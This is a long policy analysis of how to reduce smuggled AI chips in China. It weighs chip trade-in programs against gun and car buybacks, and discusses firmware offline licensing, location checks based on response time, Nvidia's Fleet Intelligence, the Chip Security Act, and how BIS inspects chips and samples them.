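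A trade-in would give lawful owners some benefits at no cost to the program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips able to verify their location would give owners a cheap way to show that they still have the chips. Governments might then have less reason to extend export controls to the owner's country. A company that expects to buy from Nvidia for another decade could value that more than a few thousand dollars per chip.

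Not every lawful owner would accept, though. Companies may worry that monitoring would expose trade secrets, and in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that states may refuse to include chips that are in sensitive military data centers. For these owners, U could exceed any plausible offer.

The calculation is different for a Chinese company with 1,000 diverted H100s. Suppose each chip is worth $25,000 there because of scarcity, and another $5,000 because it is unmonitored. The company also expects to buy 1,000 more chips through the same smuggler, at $5,000 less per chip than from its next best source. If there is a 10 percent chance that a trade-in leads investigators to the smuggler, the expected loss is $500,000.

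That loss is nearly the same however many chips the company hands in. Spread over 50 chips, it adds $10,000 to each, so the company would want at least $40,000 per chip. If it handed in all 1,000, it would want about $30,500 per chip. An offer of $20,000 is too low in both cases. An amnesty would help, but even with p at zero the company would still want $30,000 per chip.

Raising the offer to $31,000 would encourage smuggling, because anyone could buy a used H100 in Singapore for $18,500, smuggle it into China and redeem it at a profit. Accepting only chips that entered China before a cut-off date would limit this, but only if the organizers could tell when a chip arrived, and smugglers don't keep records that would show it.

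Current US licensing policy would also limit the replacement to an H200 at best, and Beijing could forbid its companies to take part. The diverted chips most likely to be traded in would be those that are failing or whose current owners bought them second-hand without knowing their history.

### A worked example with two kinds of holder

Suppose lawful owners outside the United States hold 1,000,000 H100e of chips with no built-in means of checking them, and diverted chips total 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate. Suppose also that owners trade in 80 percent of the lawful chips and 5 percent of the diverted ones. The 1,000,000 and 80 percent figures are illustrative, and 5 percent may be too high.

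The program removes 833,000 H100e, half of the ungoverned stock. Of these, 800,000 are lawful and 33,000 are diverted. Of the 827,000 left, 627,000 are diverted, so the diverted share of the ungoverned stock rises from 40 percent to 76 percent.

If no more chips arrived, about 527,000 of the remaining H100e would still be running after five years at 9 percent annual attrition, or about 185,000 at 30 percent. The table uses 9 percent attrition and varies the participation rates.

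| Lawful chips taking part | Diverted chips taking part | Removed | Diverted chips left | All chips left | Still running after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 533,000 | 627,000 | 1,127,000 | 719,000 |
| 80% | 5% | 833,000 | 627,000 | 827,000 | 527,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 983,000 | 627,000 | 677,000 | 432,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 932,000 | 528,000 | 728,000 | 464,000 |

Higher participation by lawful owners improves the total but does not change the number of diverted chips. The program removes 33,000 diverted H100e, about as many as ordinary attrition at 9 percent would remove in seven months. At the smuggling rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, smugglers would replace them in 25 days.

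The share removed also depends on how much compute has been diverted in total, which nobody knows. The same participation rates would remove 63 percent of the total at the low end of Epoch AI's interval (290,000 H100e) and 34 percent at the high end (1.6 million).

Buying 833,000 H100e at the used price of $18,500 each would cost about $15 billion. Replacing them with the same computing power in new B200s, at $75,000 each and two and a half H100e per chip, would cost about $25 billion and take about 333,000 B200s that other customers also want. Owners could pay part of the bill, since they would get newer chips that use less electricity, and Nvidia might discount a sale that it would not otherwise make. Refitting old chips would cost far less wherever it is secure enough.

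The program should be judged by the diversions it prevents as well as the 33,000 diverted chips it collects. Lawful chips can be diverted later, and the risk probably grows as they age and pass to second owners. If 5 percent of the 800,000 lawful chips would otherwise have ended up in China each year, the exchange would prevent 40,000 diversions in the first year, more than the number of diverted chips it collects. Nobody has measured that rate. Still, the better argument for a trade-in is that it closes off a future source of smuggled chips, though it does little about the ones already smuggled.

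### How participants could defeat the program

Owners would offer their worst chips first. If the program pays $20,000 for any H100, an operator with 1,000 of them will send in the ones that keep crashing. The program would then pay for chips that would soon have gone out of use anyway, and the count of H100e removed would overstate its effect.

Inspectors could test every chip and pay according to its measured speed. That seems better than testing only a sample, even though sampling would be cheaper. If n chips in a shipment are bad and inspectors test a share p of the shipment, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a formula Aarne and Petrie give for finding tampered chips at the factory. Testing 1 percent would catch at least one of 300 dead chips about 95 percent of the time. But one dead chip in a big shipment doesn't show that the owner was dishonest, and a test costs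 little next to a $20,000 payment. Tests won't stop an owner from sending in working chips that it planned to retire next month. Requiring owners to exchange whole clusters, with records of recent use, would help with that.

Returned chips could also end up back on the market. A scrap contractor who receives pallets of working H100s would be tempted to resell them, and forging a destruction certificate is no harder than forging a lease. The chips would need to be destroyed at a few supervised sites with cameras, where inspectors read each chip's identity just before it is shredded. The rest of the server matters too, because holders of diverted chips could use large numbers of scrapped circuit boards and power supplies as the spare parts they need to keep their machines running.

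Reuse policies tend to have the opposite effect. An opinion article, Fierce Network's *My cunning plan to solve America’s AI computing shortage*, proposes that large American cloud companies report and certify the accelerators they retire, with tax incentives and a clearinghouse to pass them on to other businesses. The reporting would help a census, but the resale would spread more unmonitored chips among more owners unless someone refitted them first.

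The replacement chips might also be diverted. They are worth more in China than the older chips, so a careless program could supply smugglers with Blackwells at a discount. The organizers could deliver only to sites they had inspected, hold the deposit until the chips were installed, and require regular location reports afterwards. All of this depends on the controls in the new chips working, and if they fail, the program will have spent billions making the problem worse.

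Finally, the credit would raise the price of old chips. An owner who can get $20,000 for an H100 from the program won't sell it for $15,000. Brokers would buy chips from people who don't qualify and find somebody who does. Some of those would be diverted chips with new paperwork, so the program would remove them but pay the smugglers. Destroying 800,000 H100e would also make used chips scarcer everywhere, which would make the remaining diverted ones more valuable and give their holders another reason to keep them running. Ownership rules and a cut-off date would shut out most of the brokers. An offer that falls every quarter on a published schedule would discourage people from holding chips back for a better price. No design choice would prevent the scarcity, because the program's purpose is to take chips off the market.

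### Results from gun buybacks and car scrappage

Governments have bought back guns and old cars for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Most voluntary gun buybacks in American cities have collected few guns, and those came from people unlikely to misuse them. *Money for Guns* (Callahan, Rivara and Koepsell, 1994) studied a Seattle buyback that took in 1,172 firearms. Fewer than 1 percent of the city's homes with handguns took part, and about two-thirds of the participants kept another gun. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) looked at many cities and found no evidence that buybacks reduced gun crime.

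Compulsory buybacks collect many more guns. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned semi-automatic rifles and several other types of long gun and paid owners to surrender them. It collected about 650,000, around a fifth of all the guns in the country according to *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010). Reuter and Mouzos (2003) titled their study *A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns* because the guns collected were mostly not the kind that criminals preferred. The worked example has a similar pattern, with a large total hiding a small effect on the holders of most concern. However, Leigh and Neill found a large fall in gun suicides, so removing guns from law-abiding owners was still useful.

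New Zealand's compulsory buyback in 2019 shows why the census matters. Police collected roughly 60,000 newly banned firearms. The country had licensed gun owners but had not registered most of their guns, so nobody knew how many of the banned firearms there had been. Estimates ran from about 55,000 to 240,000, which means the buyback may have collected nearly all of them or only a quarter. In *Implementing the Firearms Buy-back and Amnesty Scheme*, the Auditor-General (2020) could not say how complete it had been. A chip trade-in without a census would leave the same uncertainty about how many chips remained.

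Car scrappage is the closer comparison in one respect, since the owner gets a replacement. In 2009 the US "Cash for Clunkers" program paid up to $4,500 toward a new, more efficient car. It took in nearly 700,000 old cars and cost almost $3 billion. Li, Linn and Spiller (2013), in *Evaluating "Cash for Clunkers"*, estimated that about 45 percent of the spending went to people who would have bought a new car anyway. Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, found that buyers had mostly made their purchases a few months earlier than they otherwise would have.

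A chip program would probably waste money in the same way, because data centers replace their hardware regularly. If 45 percent of the 800,000 lawful H100e were due for replacement soon, the program would have caused only 440,000 of the removals. That figure may understate the program's effect, because data centers that replace their chips without a trade-in usually sell the old ones rather than destroy them.

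The car program also had two rules worth copying. A car had to be drivable, and its owner had to have kept it registered and insured for the past year, which kept out wrecks and cars that dealers had bought for the subsidy. Dealers then had to ruin each engine permanently by running a solution through it.

The comparison is limited because guns last for generations and earn nothing, while an H100 loses much of its value within a few years and earns money every hour it runs. Chips are also in far fewer hands, which should make lawful owners much easier to reach than gun owners. The biggest difference is jurisdiction, since Australia could ban a rifle and prosecute the people who kept it, but the United States can't do that to a company in Shenzhen. For diverted chips, the Seattle result is therefore probably a better guide than the Australian one. Even the Seattle result may be too favorable,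 because officials at American buybacks usually ask no questions, and a chip program run that way would openly pay smugglers and give the government no information about their routes.

### Could the unaccounted chips become marginal?

Aarne and Petrie concede that a census would not find everything. Governments can press companies to falsify their records, and no one could conclusively prove that a country has no secret data center. They still think the computing power left unaccounted for would probably shrink to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

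That seems right for chips in lawful hands. For diverted chips, it depends heavily on how the holders have spread them out. *If Anyone Builds It* considers data centers of 100,000 H100e easy to find and those of 10,000 probably easy too. Its commentary calls the answer unclear at 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues write more confidently that satellite imagery can easily detect undeclared data centers, but they must mean large ones. At the power use reported for the servers in the Supermicro case, 1,000 H100s need about 1.25 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district.

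The order sizes that Chinese vendors described suggest many small holdings. If the average holding were 1,000 H100e, census takers would have to find 660 holdings, probably without Beijing's help.

"Marginal" could also refer to either a share or an absolute quantity. The 627,000 diverted H100e left over in the worked example are a small and shrinking share of the world's AI computing power, but they equal 38 clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3. A program would have to remove about 97.5 percent of the diverted stock to reduce it to one such cluster. Barnett argues that the absolute quantity matters more than the share, since enough untracked chips for one large training run could undermine an agreement even if states tracked nearly everything else. He also notes that a model that needed 10,000 or more GPUs to train can run on only a few.

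Aarne and Petrie answer part of this. They want to govern the most powerful models, and whoever has the most computing power will usually stay ahead of people with leftover chips. By that standard, a few hundred thousand aging H100s scattered across China could well be marginal by 2030, but they would still matter to someone who wants to run an existing model for cyberattacks.

The claim also assumes an international agreement in which China takes part. Beijing could order its own companies to declare their chips, and use its police and electricity records to check them. The diverted stock might then become small quite quickly. A trade-in run by Washington alone would have no comparable power, and Aarne and Petrie give no reason to think it would get the same result.

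Not everyone who wants much stricter limits on AI insists on removing old chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers scrapping existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. It instead leaves the chips in place under monitoring, so that people can keep using existing models, and relies on verification and enforcement to deter cheating. That choice makes sense if inspectors can see the chips, but they can't see diverted ones.

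### Does waiting make the job bigger?

Barnett argues for acting early. Existing chips are harder to track than new ones, and smuggled chips lack the records that investigators would normally follow. Wide proliferation may be impossible to reverse in practice, and nobody knows in advance how much would be too much.

The diverted stock would grow during a delay, but an early trade-in would not prevent that growth, which comes from smuggling and can be slowed only by measures against smuggling. If smuggling continued at the rate estimated for 2025, 480,000 H100e a year, and attrition ran at 9 percent, the stock would rise from 660,000 to about 1.06 million in one year. In the worked example, a program held today would leave about 1.2 million ungoverned H100e a year from now, once new smuggled chips had arrived, and a program held a year from now with the same participation rates would leave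 about the same number.

Waiting could even save money. Astral Codex Ten says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 percent a year. If used H100s follow that trend and lawful owners add no more unmonitored chips, the $15 billion program would cost roughly $10 billion a year later. The second condition might hold if Nvidia keeps its promise to require location software abroad. If companies instead keep buying unmonitored chips, the program would have to buy those back as well.

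During a year's delay, lawful owners may resell their chips. At the assumed leak of 5 percent, about 50,000 of the million lawful H100e would move from owners who mostly accept the offer to owners who almost never do. The records also get worse, because companies close, staff leave and a second or third owner may never have had the original invoice.

That makes the census more urgent than the exchange. It needs no new hardware, costs little compared with $15 billion, and gets harder every month. It should also be announced without long notice. If Anyone Builds It considers staged deadlines, with the largest data centers declaring first and smaller ones weeks later, and acknowledges that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Announcing a trade-in a year ahead would create the same problem, because anyone with something to hide could move their servers while honest owners gathered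 their invoices.

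## Adding controls to chips already sold

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. Manufacturers can update it after a sale for far less than the cost of a new chip. If an update could make an H100 run only with official permission, governments could control chips already in service without buying them back. But somebody with access to the chip has to install the update, and people holding diverted chips have a strong incentive not to.

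### What firmware can reach

Firmware can put a chip's existing parts to new uses, but it can't add parts. If an installed chip already has a clock, a little protected memory and a secret key that identifies it, new firmware can make it count its hours of use or sign a message. Controls that need parts the chip lacks can only be built into a later chip.

| Control | What it needs | Can it reach an installed chip? |
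|---|---|---|
| Reporting location and condition | Software on the server and, for strong proof, a chip that can sign its reports | Yes, if the owner installs it |
| Stopping when a license runs out | New firmware and a few common security features | Yes, if the owner installs it |
| Resisting physical tampering | New hardware | Mostly no |

### Petrie's offline license

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version of offline licensing, in which an AI chip runs only while it holds a current license from a regulator. Researchers at CNAS and RAND had proposed the general idea earlier that year.

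The license is a small file containing one chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. If an owner edits the file to allow more cycles, the signature no longer matches.

The chip then goes through the following steps:

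1. At start-up, it looks in its memory for a license that names this chip, has a higher number than any license it has already used, allows a sensible number of cycles and has a valid signature.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number and adds the cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

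Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 can run at nearly 2 billion cycles a second, so the license would last about six days at that speed.

The chip never has to connect to the internet. The owner of an isolated cluster could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and carry the licenses in by hand. The regulator has no remote access to a running chip, so it can only decline to issue the next license. A thief could therefore use a stolen chip for a few more days, or much longer if the previous owner had saved up licenses. To limit this, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more.

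Counting cycles shows roughly how long a chip has been running, but not what it was computing, whether a weather forecast or a weapons simulation. The design is simple because the meter doesn't have to identify the work. Petrie thinks it would probably be easier to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some gaming cards in 2021, which had to recognize a particular kind of job. He roughly guesses that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, though the details of the chips are not public.

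Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a license, because they might not want the bad publicity of refusing customers. The companies could still deliver the licenses through their existing servers.

### Whether the H100 could support it

The design depends on three features, each of which blocks an easy way around it. With **firmware verification**, the chip starts only if its firmware has the manufacturer's signature, so owners can't substitute their own version that leaves out the meter. **Rollback protection** stores a minimum version number that can only go up, so owners can't reinstall a genuine version from before licensing existed. **Secure memory**, which keeps its contents without power and is hard for the owner to alter, records the chip's identity and the licenses it has used. Without it, one license might run a chip forever, or run thousands of chips.

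The evidence that the H100 has all three comes from a product brief that Nvidia published in March 2024. The brief describes a security component that checks the firmware before the GPU can start, and it lists rollback protection as one of the component's functions. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory, since it must store its minimum version number somewhere safe. That seems reasonable. The brief covers the H100 NVL, a plug-in card, but eight-GPU servers usually contain another version of the H100, which probably has similar protections.

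The brief also leaves open how much of the chip's secure memory is unused. Some of this memory is made of tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds left. If a chip had 100 and burned one for each license, six-day licenses would use them up in 600 days. To make them last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days, and in practice longer, because under this design a chip loses the rest of its license whenever it powers off. Longer licenses would also let a smuggled chip run for longer after the regulator cut it off.

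A chip without enough secure memory could generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. The owner couldn't reuse an old signature because it wouldn't match the new number. But every restart would then require contacting the regulator, which is inconvenient for an isolated data center.

The manufacturer can also make mistakes. If Nvidia signs a version with a flaw, any chip that hasn't been updated to a later version can use it indefinitely. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a driver (the software a computer uses to operate its GPU) that removed the limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its cards.

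No chip maker appears to have released an offline licensing system since Petrie wrote. Nvidia has instead built software that reports on chips but does not shut them down.

### Chips that never accept the update

Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to older firmware, but nothing forces it to install newer firmware. A diverted H100 kept offline can run the firmware it arrived with for as long as the hardware lasts.

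An update can therefore reach only owners who want something from the manufacturer or Washington. Where governments can't compel owners to install an update, Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These are good incentives for a Malaysian data center that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but they mean little to someone with smuggled chips, which Nvidia already refuses to support.

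New software might be a stronger incentive. Nvidia could make future drivers run only on chips with the licensing firmware. Holders who refused it would miss speed gains like those that updates brought to the A100. But they would lose nothing they already had, and might find other ways to get the improvements.

The update would thus reach much the same owners as a trade-in program, at a fraction of the cost. In the earlier example, if 80 percent of lawful owners and no smugglers accepted the update, it would bring 800,000 H100e under control but none of the diverted chips. The main benefit would come later, because the updated chips would be worth much less to a smuggler.

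On new chips, the factory can install the licensing firmware and set the minimum version before the first sale. If someone smuggles one of these chips and keeps it offline, it stops working when its licenses run out.

Determined holders might attack the hardware instead. Petrie acknowledges that firmware licensing on today's chips would be open to physical tampering, but expects tampering to require expensive equipment and to be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips. Expense alone may not deter holders. If a diverted H100 is worth $25,000 in China, a holder could spend several thousand dollars on each chip and still profit. Slow work and a high risk of ruining the chip would be better deterrents. A firmware flaw could undermine licensing more than any physical method, because a single exploit might work on every chip at almost no cost.

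Later chips could have packaging that shows signs of tampering, or that destroys the chip if someone tries to tamper with it. Petrie estimates that a more secure hardware version of licensing could appear in new chips within two to four years. He also recommends independent testing and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately.

### Locating a chip by its response time

Location verification doesn't limit what a chip can do. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time taken. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

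maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fiber. The signal goes out and comes back, so the distance each way is half the total distance.

| Round trip | Farthest possible distance at light speed | Farthest possible distance in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
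| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The fiber column is more realistic because most internet traffic travels through fiber. The light-speed column is safer against cheating because radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light travels through empty space.

Real networks are slower than either, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, and an owner can add more, but nothing can make a reply arrive before light could. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a given server, but not that it is far away.

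Suppose a chip belonging to a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,500 km from that server. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away and Shenzhen is farther, so the chip is not in either place.

Checking chips' locations would be harder in northern Vietnam, which is on one of the smuggling routes that C4ADS found. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, and a signal at light speed can travel 150 km and back in one millisecond. A chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within a millisecond could therefore still be in China, unless the signal went through fiber, which is slower. Several servers in different directions can narrow down the chip's location, but only if they are close enough to it.

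The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (cited by Tech Times and repeated in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). A signal in fiber travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. At that accuracy, the method can't distinguish between neighboring data centers. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Johor would pass the check even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

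All of this assumes that the key has stayed inside the chip, because a fast reply shows only that something holding the key is near the server. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage, behind a firewall or in a data center that keeps its machines off the internet for security. One silent chip is weak evidence of smuggling. At an annual failure rate of 1 to 3 percent, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would lose 10 to 30 a year. But if 500 went silent in the same week, someone should visit, and the owner should have to explain.

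### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in 2025, describing it as an optional service for data centers that wanted to track their GPUs' health. The software can also indicate which country a chip is in, according to a company statement to Wccftech.

The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free. Nvidia says the customer installs a small program on each server. The program reads temperatures, power use, errors and other machine data and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see the whole fleet on a dashboard. The program is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings.

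On newer chips, the service also provides attestation, a signed report that a chip is genuine and unaltered. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the results with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia compares the results with the expected values once a day or on request, and returns a pass or fail.

Attestation works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on Hopper. A Hopper chip such as the H100 can still appear on the dashboard, but without a signed report, whoever controls the server that sends the record could falsify it. This is a large gap, because most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were probably Hoppers.

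Nvidia doesn't explain in its technical description how the service determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays, which would fit the method above.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers could use this software to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, but no outsider has checked this figure. Even if all of them were B200s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, little more than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

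The announcement does not include a start date or list the chip models covered, as Voltgrid News notes. Nvidia also has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Without a penalty, a company could install the software, pass an audit and then remove it. Nvidia's strongest sanction would probably be to stop selling to that company, which would matter only if the company wanted more chips.

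Signed reports would have made the alleged deception in the Supermicro case much harder, at least for the B200s, because a dummy server with a real serial-number sticker can't produce one. But a rule for foreign neoclouds would not have applied to Hao Global, a Texas company.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification. The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before they were exported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a companion bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

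As of early December 2026, the measure is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text, but people familiar with the talks told Eastland that it had changed little.

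The most recent detailed wording is in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a sponsor offered in June. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements by a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
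- a location check by response time;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Commerce could therefore comply without any electronic check. The amendment also would not direct the department to require a kill switch, a function that disables a chip when it leaves an approved area, or a hardware change for location checks. Petrie's license can stop chips, so it goes beyond what the amendment would require.

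Like most export rules, the requirement would apply only when a chip moves or changes hands, so it would do little about chips already installed. A separate power could matter more for those, because it would let Commerce verify the location and owner of chips already abroad and keep a record of them, much like the census a trade-in program would need. The text permits the department to do this but doesn't require it.

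In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, criticizes this optional record and the slower schedule. The amendment allows two years to study better mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman also points out that inspections need only be periodic, although surprise visits would be much harder to prepare for.

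At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, smugglers would bring in about 240,000 H100e during the extra six months for the basic requirement. This is an upper limit on how much smuggling the delay could add, since no mechanism would stop all smuggling.

The wording also weakened between March and June. The committee version that Rehman quotes would have required companies to report to BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" this requirement. Without it, a company might notice that 500 chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS.

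### The dispute over back doors

China's main cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in for questioning over concerns about chip verification functions, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia has responded to such suspicions by saying that customers install the software themselves and that the company has no back door, meaning a hidden way into a system that bypasses its owner's control. It also told CNBC that "There is no kill switch", according to Vietnam Star.

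Nvidia has published the source code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so a suspicious buyer can inspect it. But the buyer still has to trust Nvidia about the chip's firmware and the cloud service that receives the data. The service is also an attractive target for hackers because it holds information about the location and workload of more than 100,000 GPUs.

A licensing system would carry bigger risks than a reporting tool. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licenses, and disrupting the regulator could halt data centers. Petrie suggests having several regulators sign each license, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue one. His design also gives nobody a remote connection to the chip, but Washington could still shut down a foreign customer's chips by refusing to renew their licenses. A Chinese company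 would be right to see that as a risk, and an Indian or French company might be too.

The chip industry has also argued that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

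Nvidia later decided to require its own software, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend for Blackwell chips. "Untested" is still partly fair, because the software's early users were customers who wanted it, and their use shows little about how well it works against someone trying to deceive it.

The remaining objection is that controls could reduce sales. This matters less in China than it did, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there. Elsewhere, extra checks could delay honest customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who worries that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval.

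The bill's supporters offer a similar bargain. The June text would require Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which could increase sales. Commerce would also have to assess foreign competitors every year. It could waive the requirements if rival chips without such checks were taking too much business from American ones, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and show its evidence.

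## Inspections, prosecutions and penalties

In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to find out whether it is a real business and is using American goods as it said it would. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 before the goods left and 1,786 afterwards, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total covers all kinds of controlled goods, not only AI chips.

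### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how the bureau checks on foreign buyers. Specialists search shipping and licensing records for risky exports and propose visits. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer arranges the visit with the US embassy. The officer collects evidence and recommends a rating of "favorable" if the buyer is following the rules, "unfavorable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check.

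Officers based at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the 2025 visits, and agents who travel from the United States presumably made most of the rest. There were about a dozen of these overseas-based officers in mid-2025, so each averaged roughly 135 visits in the year, or more than two a week.

American officers have no police powers in Malaysia or Thailand, so a visit depends on the consent of the buyer and the host government. If the government prevents a check, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which brings extra licensing requirements and trade restrictions, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. That gives the buyer a reason to lobby its own government to allow the check, but only if it wants more American goods. BIS says recent trade agreements require several countries to coordinate on export enforcement, though that is weaker than a right to enter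 buildings.

A visiting officer can confirm that a company exists, compare serial numbers with invoices, and see whether the building has enough power and cooling for the servers. The officer can't tell from a single visit what the chips computed last month, who used them remotely, or whether they will still be there next week.

### Budget and staff

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) lists $122 million and 299 positions for the enforcement unit in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions. It also wanted to increase enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

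The overseas staff had already grown. In June 2025 Kessler planned to increase the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). But Southeast Asia started with one officer, who also covered Australia, according to Dorsey's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *ECO* page lists eight countries under its regional office in Singapore, including Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. Kessler did not say in his testimony how many of the 25 officials work there.

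More officers would help less if BIS kept choosing its targets as it did in 2022 and 2023. The inspector general found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting records in the central system, and the specialists could find no documents at all for seven. BIS took up to 706 days to put some buyers on an internal watch list after an unverified check. The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus, so it doesn't directly measure how well BIS monitors AI chips, but its criticisms concern the general procedure.

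The inspector general also complained that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS reasonably objected that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its authority or pose little risk. But it also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying a target would encourage rushed visits. Without that assessment, it is hard to say whether 65 officials would be enough.

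### What random sampling can find

An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a share d of the chips that a site should hold is missing. The inspector picks k serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's delivery records and asks to see each chip. Each one is present with probability 1 − d, so the chance that all of them are present is (1 − d)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

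1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

With 10 percent missing and 20 checks, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

| Share missing | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Sixty checks work about as well for a site with 17,000 chips as for one with 1,700, so one officer could audit a large data center in a day or two if the operator cooperated. The officer must choose the serial numbers from the delivery records, because a sample taken from the machines on site would miss any that had been sent to China.

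The formula also assumes that the inspector can recognize a missing chip. If a fake in its place passes inspection with probability f, the share of missing chips that the inspector can detect falls from d to d × (1 − f). If 10 percent of the chips are missing and half of the fakes pass, the inspector can detect only 5 percent, and 20 checks find a gap only 64 percent of the time. If every fake passes, the chance of finding a gap is zero no matter how many chips the inspector checks. This allegedly happened at Company-1's warehouses, where Supermicro's staff counted 2,107 servers without detecting the fakes.

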